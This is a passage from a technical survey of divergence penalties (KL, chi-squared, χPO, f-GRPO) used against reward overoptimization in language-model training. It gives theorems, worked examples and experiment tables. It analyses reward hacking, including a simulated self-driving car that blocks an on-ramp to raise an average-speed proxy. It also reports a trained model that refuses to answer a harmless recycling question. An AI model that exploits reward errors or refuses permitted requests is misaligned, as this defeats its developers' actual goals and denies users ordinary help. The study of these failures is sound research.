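where c is a constant that makes w average to 1. The solution is w = W(exp((U − c)/β)), where W is the Lambert function: W(x) is the number w for which w exp(w) = x. When the reward is well above c, the term w dominates and the density ratio grows almost linearly, as it does under chi-squared. When the reward is well below c, log w dominates and the ratio shrinks exponentially, as it does under KL. The table gives the density ratio of an output whose reward is some multiple of β above or below that of an output that keeps its base probability.

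| Reward difference | KL | Mixed penalty |
|---|---|---|
| −5β | 0.007 | 0.018 |
| β | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 5β | 148 | 4.5 |
| 20β | 4.9 × 10⁸ | 18 |

If rewards span a range R, the density ratio w under the mixed penalty is at most 1 + R/β, the same limit as for chi-squared alone. Because w averages 1, some output has w ≤ 1 and therefore φ(w) ≤ 1. No other output's reward is more than R higher, so φ(w) is at most 1 + R/β everywhere. When w is above 1, it is smaller than φ(w), so the same bound applies to w. The lowest possible ratio is of order exp(−R/β), as under KL.

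At the same β, the mixed penalty discourages departures from the reference policy more strongly than either of its parts. In the earlier example with rewards 0, 1, 2 and a faulty 10, the chi-squared optimum at β = 1 produces the faulty output 9.9% of the time and has an average true reward of 1.36. The mixed optimum produces the faulty output 7.8% of the time, but its average true reward is only 1.14 because it still produces the worst output 12.5% of the time.

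χPO also clips the difference βφ(w(y⁺)) − βφ(w(y⁻)) to the range from −2R to 2R. Two true rewards can differ by at most R, so a fitted difference larger than 2R must be wrong. Once a comparison reaches the limit, the loss is flat and that comparison stops influencing training. In DPO, a policy can always improve its score on a comparison by making the rejected response even less likely.

### The guarantee

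Let V be the reward that drives the labelers' choices, with values between 0 and R. Suppose the training data contain n comparisons between responses sampled from the base policy, and the policy class (the set of policies that training can reach) contains N policies. Let B be the largest difference in implied reward between two outputs under any policy in the class. Theorem 3.1 of Huang and colleagues involves the quantity

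ε² = B² exp(4R) log(N/δ) / n,

which bounds the mean squared error of the fitted reward under the base policy, up to a constant factor. With probability at least 1 − δ, the χPO policy π̂ satisfies

E\*[V] − E_π̂[V] ≲ ε√C\* + βC\* + ε²/β

for every comparison policy π\*. Here E\* is the average under π\*, C\* is the coverage of π\* (its average density ratio, or 1 plus its chi-squared divergence), and ≲ hides a constant factor. The second term is the cost of penalizing π\* itself, and the third is the damage from exploiting errors in the fitted reward. Setting β to ε/√C\* balances them and leaves a shortfall of order ε√C\*.

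A policy that samples only from the best 10% of the base policy's outputs has a coverage of 10, and one that samples only from the best 0.1% has a coverage of 1,000. For the same shortfall, χPO needs about 100 times as many comparisons to match the second policy as to match the first. The base policy has a coverage of 1, so with β = ε the χPO policy is worse than the base policy by at most a multiple of ε.

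Researchers call this a *single-policy* guarantee, because the number of comparisons depends only on the coverage of the policy that χPO has to match. The known guarantees for DPO depend on the largest coverage of any policy in the class. If the class includes a policy that always gives an answer the base policy produces once in a billion samples, that largest coverage is a billion, even when the best policy has a coverage of 2.

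The best value of β depends on C\*, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to select β from the data. Setting β = ε requires no knowledge of the comparison policy, but it weakens the guarantee from ε√C\* to εC\*.

The constants are also very large. With R = 1 and B = 2, the general version of the theorem requires at least a million times C\* log(N/δ) comparisons before the bound falls below 1, the full range of the reward. The paper's experiment used 92,900 comparisons. The theorem is therefore useful for understanding how the shortfall scales with coverage and data, but not for estimating its size in that experiment. The factor exp(4R) comes from the Bradley–Terry model. When two rewards are far apart, labelers nearly always agree, so their choices reveal little about the exact difference.

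The ICLR 2025 version of the paper calls χPO a "theoretical algorithm" and claims it is the first "simple, yet general-purpose" method with provable robustness to overoptimization. The preprint instead calls it practical.

### Why the chi-squared term gives this guarantee

The proof starts with the reward that the trained policy implies, r̂ = βφ(ŵ), where ŵ is that policy's density ratio. The loss is the usual one for fitting a reward model to comparisons, so r̂ accurately predicts differences in V for pairs of base outputs. The same equation is also the condition for a policy to be optimal for r̂ under the mixed penalty. χPO therefore produces the same policy as fitting r̂ first and then optimizing it under that penalty.

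The fitted reward may still be wrong about outputs that the base policy rarely produces. Let e be its error, measured relative to an average base output. For any policy π with density ratio w and coverage C, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

E_π[|e|] = E₀[w|e|] ≤ √E₀[w²] √E₀[e²] ≤ ε√C.

So a policy's coverage limits the reward model's average error on the policy's outputs. KL divergence doesn't provide such a limit because, as in the heavy-tailed examples, it grows only logarithmically as a policy moves a fixed share of its probability onto rarer outputs. The error can grow faster, since an output with base probability q can have an error of ε/√q without pushing the mean squared error above ε².

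In the last step, the penalty cancels this error. The trained policy has the highest penalized value under r̂, so its shortfall in true reward is at most the sum of two quantities:

- for π\*, the amount by which r̂ may underrate it, plus its penalty, which together come to about ε√C\* + βC\*;
- for π̂, the amount by which r̂ may overrate it, minus its penalty, which is at most ε√Ĉ − (β/2)(Ĉ − 1), where Ĉ is the coverage of π̂.

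The second expression is a downward-curving quadratic in √Ĉ with maximum ε²/(2β) + β/2, so the bound does not depend on the trained policy's coverage Ĉ. Under a KL penalty, the subtracted term is at most β log Ĉ, which grows more slowly than ε√Ĉ, so the bound still depends on how far the policy may move.

This argument is an instance of *pessimism*, a principle from offline reinforcement learning, where a policy has to learn from a fixed dataset. A pessimistic method rates each policy by the lowest value that the data plausibly allow. Optimizing the estimated value directly tends to select policies whose value the data overstate. The chi-squared penalty produces a pessimistic rating because, for every β and C,

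ε√C ≤ (β/2)C + ε²/(2β).

The right-hand side is the chi-squared penalty plus a constant. Subtracting this sum from a policy's estimated reward gives a number that the true reward is unlikely to fall below. The same penalty can also be used to choose among sampled responses without training, as a later section explains.

### An example with four outputs

Huang and colleagues construct a case that defeats DPO. The base policy has four possible outputs:

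- a safe output with reward 1/2, which it produces half the time;
- an excellent output with reward 1 and a bad output with reward 0, each with probability 1/(2n);
- a filler output with reward 0, which takes up the remaining probability.

The learner knows that the reward function is either this one or the same function with the excellent and bad outputs swapped. When the number of comparisons n is large, there is about a 13% chance that neither rare output appears in the data. Both reward functions then fit the data equally well, and the example assumes that the learner picks the wrong one. No method can find the excellent output from such data, but a good method should still learn to give the safe one.

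For n = 100 and β = 0.1, the optimal policies under the wrong reward are:

| | Base policy | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe output | 50% | 40.2% | 93.4% |
| Bad output | 0.5% | 59.6% | 2.9% |
| Excellent output | 0.5% | 0.003% | 0.04% |
| Filler | 49% | 0.3% | 3.7% |
| Average true reward | 0.255 | 0.20 | 0.47 |

DPO does worse here than the base policy. It lowers the probability of the safe output, even though that is the better of the two outputs in the data. Several groups have seen DPO reduce the probability of both preferred and rejected responses during training, and Huang and colleagues suggest that this kind of extrapolation could explain this.

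DPO works in this version of the example if β is larger. At β = 0.2, it gives the safe output 83% of the time, and its average true reward is 0.42. More generally, with β = 1/log n, its average true reward is about 1/√n below that of always giving the safe output.

The full proof therefore adds a second, equally common prompt, where the safe output has reward log 2/(2 log n), about 0.075 at n = 100, and every other output has reward 0. Both candidate reward functions are correct on this prompt, but the difference in reward is so small that a policy strongly favors the safe output only if β is small. At β = 0.2, DPO's policy gives the safe output only 59% of the time. DPO needs a large β for the first prompt and a small one for the second, while χPO can use a small β for both because its density ratio on the bad output grows only in proportion to 1/β.

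The next table gives the average shortfall over both prompts relative to a policy that always gives the safe output. Each method uses its best-performing β.

| n | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.057 | 0.024 |
| 10,000 | 0.013 | 0.0013 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0057 | 0.00003 |

DPO's shortfall shrinks only as 1/log n, so each further reduction requires far more data. Adding a supervised loss to keep the policy close to the base policy's outputs, a remedy other researchers had proposed, doesn't help in this example.

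However, DPO's loss with the best β is small in absolute terms. The example is also constructed for this proof, with a second prompt whose reward changes with n and a learner that always breaks the tie the wrong way. It proves that DPO cannot have a guarantee like χPO's, but it doesn't show how often real data cause this problem. The loss is much larger with a badly chosen β, as it was in the experiment.

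### The summarization experiment

Huang and colleagues tested χPO on the Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues collected. The base policy was Pythia-1b, a one-billion-parameter language model, fine-tuned to summarize. GPT-4o compared the trained models' summaries of 512 posts with the reference summaries in the dataset. The table gives win rates at the end of training, averaged over three random seeds, with standard errors.

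| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% ± 1.3 | 55.8% ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% ± 0.6 | 50.3% ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% ± 1.6 | 38.0% ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% ± 1.6 | 14.7% ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% ± 2.3 | 3.4% ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% ± 0.8 | 0.5% ± 0.2 |

The first row, one epoch (one pass through the training data) at β = 0.05, is a standard setting for DPO and the best one for both methods. The difference there is 0.7 points, with a standard error of about 2.5, which is too small to show that either method is better. The table may understate DPO's best result, because DPO's win rate peaked about halfway through the first epoch and the table includes only results from the end of training.

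Outside that setting, χPO was clearly more robust. At β = 0.005, DPO nearly always lost to the reference summaries, while χPO still won about half its comparisons. This robustness would help a developer who cannot tune β carefully. But χPO also got worse with long training. At β = 0.05, its win rate was 8.5 points lower after four epochs than after one.

Comparing the methods at equal β favors χPO, because its penalty contains DPO's KL penalty and adds a second one. At the same β, χPO's KL divergence from the base policy was significantly lower than DPO's, so some of its advantage at β = 0.005 must come from the penalty's strength rather than its shape. Isolating the effect of the shape would require comparing the win rates of χPO and DPO policies with the same KL divergence from the base policy, or at least testing DPO at some values of β above 0.05. The paper says χPO is robust over two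 orders of magnitude of β, but the two values in the table differ by only one order of magnitude.

Most of the χPO runs also used a modified chi-squared penalty. Large density ratios can make training unstable, so Huang and colleagues used the function w^a + γ log w and searched over a ∈ {1/4, 1} and γ ∈ {0.1, 1} at a fixed β. DPO has no corresponding parameters, so χPO had more chances to find a good setting. The paper's list of final settings gives a as 1.25 or 2.00, which matches the searched values if the list reports 1 + a. In that case, only the two-epoch run at β = 0.05 used a = 1, and the other five rows used a = 1/4.

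With a = 1/4, the penalty corresponds to p = 1.25 in the power family, between KL and chi-squared. The density ratio then grows like the fourth power of the reward instead of linearly. For rewards that span a range of 1 and β = 0.005, the ratio can reach about 1.6 billion, compared with about 200 for a = 1 and exp(200) for KL. This penalty keeps the objective bounded only if the average of U⁵ is finite, so Pareto errors must have a tail index above 5, compared with above 2 for chi-squared. Huang and colleagues say their proof method also works for these weaker penalties, though the shortfall shrinks more slowly as n grows. The experiment is thus mostly evidence for adding some power of the density ratio to DPO's logarithm, rather than for chi-squared in particular.

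### Which errors the theorem covers

The theorem defines the true reward as whatever reward explains the labelers' choices. If labelers prefer longer summaries regardless of quality, V includes a bonus for length, and χPO will learn it. The theorem counts only the gap between the fitted reward and the labelers' reward as error. That gap comes from limited data, so more comparisons reduce ε but do not remove the length bias.

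The theorem also assumes that rewards are bounded, so it doesn't apply to the heavy-tailed reward errors discussed in earlier sections. When Huang and colleagues call the χPO policy "heavy-tailed", they mean that it spreads its probability over more outputs than the DPO policy does, not that the reward errors are heavy-tailed.

The proof does extend to heavy-tailed errors with finite variance, as long as the variance is small. Let ε now be the standard deviation of the reward error X under the base policy, and let χ\*² be the chi-squared divergence of π\*. The same steps show that the optimum under a chi-squared penalty falls short of π\* by at most

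εχ\* + (β/2)χ\*² + ε²/(2β).

The best β reduces this to 2εχ\*. The true gain of π\* over the base policy is at most σ_V χ\*, where σ_V is the standard deviation of V, so the bound can guarantee an improvement only if ε is less than half of σ_V. In the earlier example with a Pareto error of tail index 3, σ_V is 1 and ε is 0.87, so the bound guarantees no improvement, even though the best β achieves a true gain of 1.1. If the error's variance is infinite, so is the bound.

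Two of the other assumptions are hard to satisfy with a language model. The policy class must contain the optimum under the mixed penalty, and the rewards implied by each policy in the class must stay within a range B, which limits the policy's density ratio to roughly B/β. Huang and colleagues point out that a suitable class always exists when rewards are bounded, whereas any class that contains DPO's optimum may have to allow ratios of order exp(R/β). But a neural network can represent policies with far larger ratios, which makes B large and increases the bound in proportion. The ratio is computed over the whole response, so in long responses, small changes to each token's probability can make it enormous.

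A second algorithm in the paper, χ²-RLHF, avoids B by fitting a separate reward model and then optimizing its score minus a smoothed penalty:

β E_π[w/(1 + ηw)].

For small w, this is the chi-squared penalty up to a constant. For very large w, the penalty per unit of probability levels off at β/η, which keeps rare responses from dominating sample-based estimates. The theorem for this algorithm allows η up to β/(8R). At that value, the penalty levels off at 8R, far more than the reward of any response, so a policy cannot gain by going past the point where the penalty flattens.

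The guarantee also depends on the Bradley–Terry model. Real preferences can be circular, with people preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. No single reward describes such preferences, so the goal becomes finding a policy that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have a single-policy guarantee in this setting. They give two problems that differ only in people's preferences, each with a best policy whose density ratio never exceeds 2. For any number of comparisons, every algorithm has a substantial expected loss on at least one of these problems, because identifying the best policy also requires knowing how it would do against opponents that the data don't cover. An iterated version of χPO has a guarantee, but only if the data cover a nearly optimal reply to every policy.

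### Guarantees for KL

KL's weakness in this theory depends partly on the performance measure. Huang and colleagues measure true reward alone. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) measures true reward minus the penalty, and on that measure a KL penalty also has a good single-policy guarantee.

Their algorithm for KL makes the reward estimate pessimistic. It fits a reward to the data, subtracts an allowance for uncertainty that is larger for outputs the data cover poorly, and tilts the base policy exponentially by the result. To come within h of the best penalized value, it needs a number of samples of order

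(coverage of the KL optimum) / (βh),

times a factor for the size of the reward class. Earlier results needed either 1/h² samples or good coverage of all policies. Zhao and colleagues also prove that the dependence on coverage is unavoidable under KL, although their upper and lower bounds use slightly different measures of it. For chi-squared, and for any other f whose curvature stays above a positive constant, about 1/(βh) samples are enough. The algorithm then needs no allowance for uncertainty, and coverage doesn't matter at all.

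The difference comes from which policy the squared reward error is averaged under. Under a chi-squared penalty, the loss in penalized value is at most 1/β times the mean squared error under the base policy, which produced the data. Under KL, the error is instead averaged under a tilted policy somewhere between the fitted optimum and the true one, which may favor outputs with little data. The allowance solves this problem. If the estimated reward is never too high, tilting by it moves probability away from the outputs whose reward it underestimates most, so the mean squared error under the tilted policy is no larger than under the true optimum.

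The allowance would also make KL work in the four-output example. The excellent and bad outputs are both missing from the data, so a pessimistic estimate lowers their rewards, and the policy can use a small β without favoring the bad one. The advantage of chi-squared is convenience, because it replaces a separate uncertainty estimate for every output with the density ratio, which the model can compute. Zhao and colleagues refer to heuristics for making such estimates for neural networks.

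A guarantee on the penalized value is easier to achieve when β is large, because both the best policy and the learned one then stay close to the base policy. To get back to true reward, one has to add the penalty of the comparison policy. For chi-squared, the shortfall in true reward becomes at most about

ε²/β + (β/2)χ\*²,

and the best β makes this of order εχ\*, in line with the χPO theorem. Under KL, the added term is β times the KL divergence of the comparison policy. Making it small requires a small β, and the coverage of the KL optimum can then approach exp(R/β). The favorable result for KL is therefore most useful to a developer who wants the policy to stay near the base policy for its own sake.

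Zhao and colleagues tested the theory on small simulated problems and on the MNIST images of handwritten digits, varying how well the base policy covered the good choices. Under KL, poor coverage led to a larger shortfall in penalized value until the sample was large, but under chi-squared this effect disappeared at smaller sample sizes.

When a developer can keep collecting comparisons during training, coverage matters less, because new labels correct the reward on whatever outputs the policy produces. Wu and colleagues study this setting for the mixed penalty, KL and several other divergences. For all of them, the total loss in penalized value over T rounds grows only like log T. The bound includes a constant that is 1 for KL and the largest value of 1/(1 + 2w) for their version of the mixed penalty. The latter is close to 1 whenever the policy makes any output rare, so the bound gives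 the mixed penalty almost no advantage over KL.

Other researchers have extended the offline theory. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) uses numerical ratings of responses alongside comparisons, and relies on the mixed penalty for its single-policy guarantee. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) introduces PEPO, an algorithm that has a single-policy guarantee at every β when the sets of prompts and responses are finite, again for the penalized value. χPO's theorem assumes that the comparisons come from the base policy, while PEPO doesn't require knowledge of the distribution they came from.

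## Other divergences tested on language models

Researchers have trained language models with forward KL, Jensen–Shannon, total variation, Hellinger, α- and Rényi divergences, though some of the methods don't use the divergence as a penalty. Most of these experiments used rewards with a maximum, and many used a reward that defines the goal exactly, such as the correctness of a final answer. They therefore show how a divergence affects diversity and stability, but seldom how well it protects against errors in the reward.

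### Training towards a fixed target

*Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) uses the divergence as a training loss. It fixes a target distribution p and trains the policy π to minimize its divergence from p. One of the targets is the exponentially tilted base policy. For this target, using KL as the loss is the same as ordinary training with a KL penalty. With any other divergence, a perfectly trained model would still reach the same tilted policy, so the choice of loss cannot remove the effect of a reward error. The losses produce different policies only because real training falls short of the target.

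The sentiment task used GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, and the reward was the logarithm of a classifier's probability that a text is positive. At β = 0.1, the target upweights a text to which the classifier assigns probability 0.9 about 357 times as much as one to which it assigns 0.5. Training with KL produced the highest sentiment scores but the least varied text. It came closest to the target in KL but did badly on the other three divergences that Go and colleagues tracked. Training with forward KL, total variation or Jensen–Shannon reduced all four divergences.

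The gradient explains much of this, because minimizing the divergence is equivalent to reinforcement learning with the reward −f′(π/p). If the policy produces a text far more often than the target does, this reward falls without limit under KL, so the policy quickly stops producing such texts. The reward never falls below 0 under forward KL or below −log 2 under Jensen–Shannon. If the policy produces a text too rarely, the forward KL reward, p/π, can be enormous. For example, one task required every text to contain "Wikileaks", a word that the base model uses in 8 of every million texts. At the start of training, a text with the word gets a reward of 125,000 under forward KL and about 11 under Jensen–Shannon.

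On the word tasks, forward KL did worse than the other losses, even when Go and colleagues measured the result in forward KL. They suspect its noisy rewards are the cause, though larger batches reduced the noise without closing the gap. Across tasks, KL gave high scores with little diversity, while forward KL gave low scores with high diversity. No other loss beat Jensen–Shannon on both score and diversity. The methods ranked in the same order on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters.

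In most of these tasks, the training reward also served as the measure of success. Summarization was an exception, where the reward checked whether the names in a summary appeared in the source article. The summaries also came to overlap more with human-written summaries that were not used in training.

### Diversity in preference training

Wang and colleagues use the divergence as a penalty, through their extension of DPO to other divergences. They trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on human comparisons of chatbot responses. Accuracy in the table is agreement with the human choices. They measured diversity on 25 responses per prompt, using self-BLEU, which is the overlap between responses, and distinct-2, which is the share of word pairs that are distinct.

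| Penalty | Accuracy | Entropy | Self-BLEU | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 67.2% | 12.25 | 0.880 | 0.151 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 66.8% | 12.31 | 0.878 | 0.159 |
| α = 0.3 | 59.8% | 12.85 | 0.849 | 0.199 |
| α = 0.5 | 61.7% | 12.90 | 0.841 | 0.206 |
| α = 0.7 | 57.4% | 12.98 | 0.839 | 0.202 |
| Forward KL | 54.3% | 13.01 | 0.834 | 0.210 |

Every accuracy in the paper is a multiple of 1/256, which suggests that the test used 256 comparisons and that the standard error is about 3 points. If so, the accuracies for KL and Jensen–Shannon differ by one comparison, and forward KL is hardly better than guessing.

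The extra diversity may partly reflect a smaller change in the model. The loss depends on β times the difference in f′(w) between the preferred and the rejected response. Suppose β is 0.1 and this product has to reach 2, which corresponds to an 88% chance that a labeler prefers the first response. Under KL, the preferred response's density ratio must be about 5 × 10⁸ times the rejected one's. Under forward KL, f′(w) is −1/w, so making the rejected response 21 times less likely is enough. Making the preferred response more likely adds at most 0.1 to the product. As with χPO, only a comparison at equal divergence would show how much the shape of the divergence itself matters.

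Wang and colleagues also compared their DPO variants with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on film reviews, using GPT-2-large and a sentiment classifier as the true reward. The DPO variants achieved higher reward than PPO at a given divergence. KL again gave the lowest entropy and forward KL the highest. In a separate test on general questions, GPT-4 rated the DPO variants' answers about as good as PPO's or better.

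PPO became unstable when the forward KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty was part of the reward. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the wide range of these penalties. Their formula may also have contributed, if their code followed it. It averages f(w) over the trained policy's outputs, whereas an f-divergence averages it over the base policy's. For forward KL, this turns the penalty into minus the ordinary KL, which would reward the policy for moving away from the base policy.

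### Keeping solved problems solved

When a program can check the answers, the proxy and the true reward nearly coincide, but training can still make a model less likely to solve a problem at least once in 16 attempts (pass@16), even as it becomes more likely to solve it on a single attempt. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tries to prevent the drop in pass@16 with a penalty that applies only to questions the base model already answers reliably. On the other questions, the model trains on the reward alone.

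Llama-3.1-8B was trained to write database queries. The table gives single-answer accuracy and pass@16 on the Bird test set, pass@16 on Spider (a second set of database questions), and an average over mathematics benchmarks that allow many attempts. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same question, and DAPO is a variant of it. Neither used a divergence penalty here.

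| | Bird, one answer | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| DAPO | 60.0 | 69.0 | 76.7 | 52.6 |
| KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| α = 0.2 | 60.1 | 69.1 | 80.1 | 57.9 |
| α = 0.8 | 60.5 | 70.4 | 83.6 | 58.8 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

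The optimal policy under a KL penalty doesn't lose diversity in this setting, although Li and colleagues blame the penalty for narrowing the policy. The optimal density ratio depends only on the reward, so if f is strictly convex and answers are either right or wrong, every right answer to a question gets the same ratio. The optimal policy therefore chooses among right answers in the same proportions as the base model, and its pass@16 cannot be lower than the base model's. The choice of divergence affects only how often the optimal policy is right at a given β. The losses in the table must come from how training proceeds.

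Forward KL helps training in a simple way. Up to a constant, it is the average of −log π over the base model's answers, so minimizing it is supervised learning on those answers. Li and colleagues collect correct answers from the base model once, before training, and call the effect rehearsal. (*RSPO* (2025), which trains models by self-play, also estimates forward KL from reference samples in one of its versions. In another, it uses samples from the trained policy and reweights them.)

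Which questions are penalized may matter as much as which divergence is used. An α-divergence approaches KL as α falls to zero, yet the run with α = 0.2 scored 9 points higher than the KL run on mathematics. The KL run, a standard baseline, probably penalized every question. When Li and colleagues applied the Jensen–Shannon term to every question, pass@16 on Bird rose to 76.6, above the base model, but single-answer accuracy fell to 57.4. When they applied it only to the 8% of questions that the base model answered correctly in all eight attempts, pass@16 was 73.5 and single-answer accuracy was 61.4.

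Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's multi-attempt average from 65.4 to 70.4 with forward KL, 70.7 with Jensen–Shannon, and 68.0 with KL.

### Divergence between good and bad outputs

Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *f-GRPO & Beyond*, give the divergence a different role. Their method, f-GRPO, samples a group of responses to a prompt and splits them into those with above-average and below-average rewards. It then estimates the f-divergence between the two groups' distributions and trains the policy to make the estimate as large as possible. The estimate uses the standard formula

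D(P, Q) = max over T of E_P[T] − E_Q[f\*(T)],

where P is the distribution of good responses, Q that of bad ones, and T a score for each response. Haldar and colleagues set T to an increasing function of β log w, so to separate the groups the policy has to make good responses more likely and bad ones less likely.

This divergence doesn't hold the policy near the base policy. The two groups never overlap, so the best score separates them completely, whatever the value of β. Haldar and colleagues prove that, in the limit of large groups, each round of exact training removes all below-average responses, and repeated rounds lead to the highest available reward. A developer wants this if the reward is correct, but if the reward is a flawed proxy, such training would fully exploit its errors. Actual training stops well before this limit.

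On mathematics, with right-or-wrong rewards, f-GRPO's gains over GRPO were small. A 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 60.6% on the MATH500 benchmark after GRPO and between 61.2% and 61.9% after the six versions of f-GRPO. On the harder AIME24 problems, five of the six did worse than GRPO. Across two model sizes and three training sets, Jensen–Shannon had the best mean rank, 3.0 out of 8, compared with 4.3 for KL and 4.9 for GRPO.

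The safety experiments separated the proxy from the goal by training on a learned reward model and evaluating resistance to attacks, recognition of toxic text and general ability. GRPO did badly, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with it refused even to explain how recycling reduces a carbon footprint. Haldar and colleagues also tested a hybrid, f-HAL, that adds a loss on human-labeled pairs of good and bad responses. The table gives each method's overall score.

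| Divergence | 7B, labeled pairs only | 7B, hybrid | 7B, reward model only | 1.5B, reward model only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 51.2 | 53.3 | 40.2 | 31.3 |
| Chi-squared | 66.1 | 62.3 | 54.6 | 27.2 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 53.0 | 56.8 | 46.1 | 27.2 |
| Hellinger | 56.9 | 56.2 | 45.1 | 35.0 |
| Forward KL | 63.9 | 66.3 | 47.7 | 32.5 |
| Total variation | 58.5 | 64.3 | 37.0 | 26.8 |
| GRPO | – | – | 38.2 | 16.8 |

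Adding labeled pairs raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score by 8 to 27 points, depending on the divergence. No divergence was consistently best. With only the reward model, chi-squared ranked first of the six at 7 billion parameters but fifth at 1.5 billion. The chi-squared function here compares good responses with bad ones, rather than the trained policy with the base policy, so its success at the larger size is not evidence for a chi-squared penalty.

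### Collecting comparisons during training

In Wu and colleagues' online setting, the divergence is again a penalty. Their first algorithm adds a bonus to a response's estimated reward when the data leave that reward uncertain. It samples one response from the current policy and one from the previous policy, obtains a preference between them, and updates on the result. The bonus can take a lot of computation, so their second algorithm instead samples more often where a small error in the reward would change the policy most.

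For an output with density ratio w, that sensitivity is proportional to 1/f″(w). Under KL it equals w, so the algorithm's main sampling rule is to sample from the current policy. Under forward KL it equals w², which concentrates sampling on outputs the policy already favors. Under the mix of chi-squared and KL it equals w/(1 + 2w), which levels off as w grows.

The log T bound on total loss described earlier applies to the first algorithm, while the second algorithm's loss after T rounds shrinks like 1/T. The constant in the log T bound includes the largest value of 1/(w f″(w)), which for forward KL is the largest density ratio of any policy that could be optimal. If such a policy makes some output a million times more likely than the reference policy does, the bound is a million times weaker than for KL.

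Wu and colleagues tested their algorithms only in simulations with ten actions and a known true reward. The mixed penalty and a mix of KL with forward KL gave smaller losses than KL alone. However, each loss includes the method's own penalty, so the comparison doesn't establish which policy earned the most true reward.

### Why bounded rewards help

Under forward KL, Hellinger, Jensen–Shannon and total variation penalties, the slope of f has an upper limit L, so an unbounded reward can always outgrow the penalty. If rewards span a range R, the reward λ at which an output keeps its base probability lies within that range, so the slope f′(w) at density ratio w is at most R/β. Every density ratio then stays below a fixed cap if β is above R/L. At β = 2R, the cap is 2 under forward KL and 4.7 under Jensen–Shannon, compared with 1.6 under KL.

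This cap alone can't explain the successful experiments, because it requires a β too large to allow much optimization. With a cap of 2, a model that is right 10% of the time can reach at most 20%.

Ties at the top of the reward scale matter more. If a share p of the base policy's outputs gets the maximum reward, those outputs all have the same density ratio under a strictly convex f, and that ratio cannot exceed 1/p. Suppose 10% of answers are correct and one in a million is a wrong answer that also gets the maximum reward from the checker. The wrong answer can become at most ten times as likely, under any such penalty and at any β.

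The protection disappears if the faulty output is the only one with the highest reward. Rewards were also bounded in the earlier example with a one-in-a-million output, yet the optimal policies under forward KL and Jensen–Shannon produced that output most of the time. Training may still avoid such an output, since a method that samples eight or 16 responses per prompt will rarely encounter it. Scores from a learned reward model seldom tie, so with such a model this rare sampling is the only protection.

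Few tests combine a very wide range of rewards with a separate measure of quality, but the Rényi experiments of Zhang and colleagues did. They used the artificially stretched rewards described earlier and also token sequences that exploit weaknesses in the reward model. In both cases, the proxy and gold rewards stayed closer together at higher orders than under KL. Tsallis divergences, another proposed alternative, are the same as the power family up to a constant factor. The α-divergence runs above therefore cover Tsallis orders between 0 and 1, and the χPO runs with a = 1/4 come close to testing order 1.25, with a KL term added.

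## Chi-squared penalties in reinforcement learning

A chi-squared penalty can also protect against reward errors when an agent acts over many steps, but it must cover both the states the agent reaches and the actions it takes. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the best policy under such a penalty never does worse than the base policy if the proxy and true rewards are correlated and the penalty is strong enough. In their experiments, penalizing states instead of actions helped more than switching from KL to chi-squared.

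### Correlated proxies and occupancy measures

An agent repeatedly observes a state, takes an action and moves to a new state. Its *occupancy measure* is the share of time it spends on each state–action pair, where each step has γ times the weight of the one before, for some γ below 1. The agent's average reward is the reward averaged over this distribution, so the earlier formulas apply with state–action pairs in place of outputs. The density ratio w of a pair is its share under the new policy divided by its share under the base policy.

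Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy *correlated* if its correlation r with the true reward is positive over the state-action pairs that the base policy visits. They define reward hacking as optimizing such a proxy and ending up with less true reward than the base policy. In one of their simulations, a few self-driving cars merge onto a highway among human drivers. Average speed is a correlated proxy for short commutes because the two go together in ordinary traffic. But the policy with the highest average speed parks a car on the on-ramp permanently, so highway traffic flows freely while the drivers behind the parked car never arrive. The correlation doesn't reflect this case because human drivers almost never park on a ramp.

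A learned reward model meets the definition if it is accurate on the base policy's behavior. If its mean squared error there is at most ε times the true reward's variance, then r is at least 1 − ε.

### The guarantee

Measure the proxy gain in standard deviations of U under the base policy and call it G_U. Measure the true gain in standard deviations of V and call it G_V. Theorem 5.1 of Laidlaw and colleagues states that

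G_V ≥ (G_U − √(1 − r²) √χ²) / r,

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the occupancy measures. The new policy must not visit any pair that the base policy never visits, since the true reward there could be anything.

To prove it, rescale both rewards to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy, and call the results u and v. The error e = u − rv then has mean 0 and variance 1 + r² − 2r² = 1 − r². Under the new policy, its average is

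E₀[we] = E₀[(w − 1)e] ≤ √E₀[e²] √E₀[(w − 1)²] = √(1 − r²) √χ²,

by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. This average is also G_U − rG_V, and rearranging gives the theorem. The proof never assumes that error and quality are independent, only that both rewards have finite variance, the same condition that chi-squared needs against heavy-tailed errors.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, find the worst true reward that has correlation r with the proxy. Their bound is

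G_V ≥ rG_U − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − G_U²).

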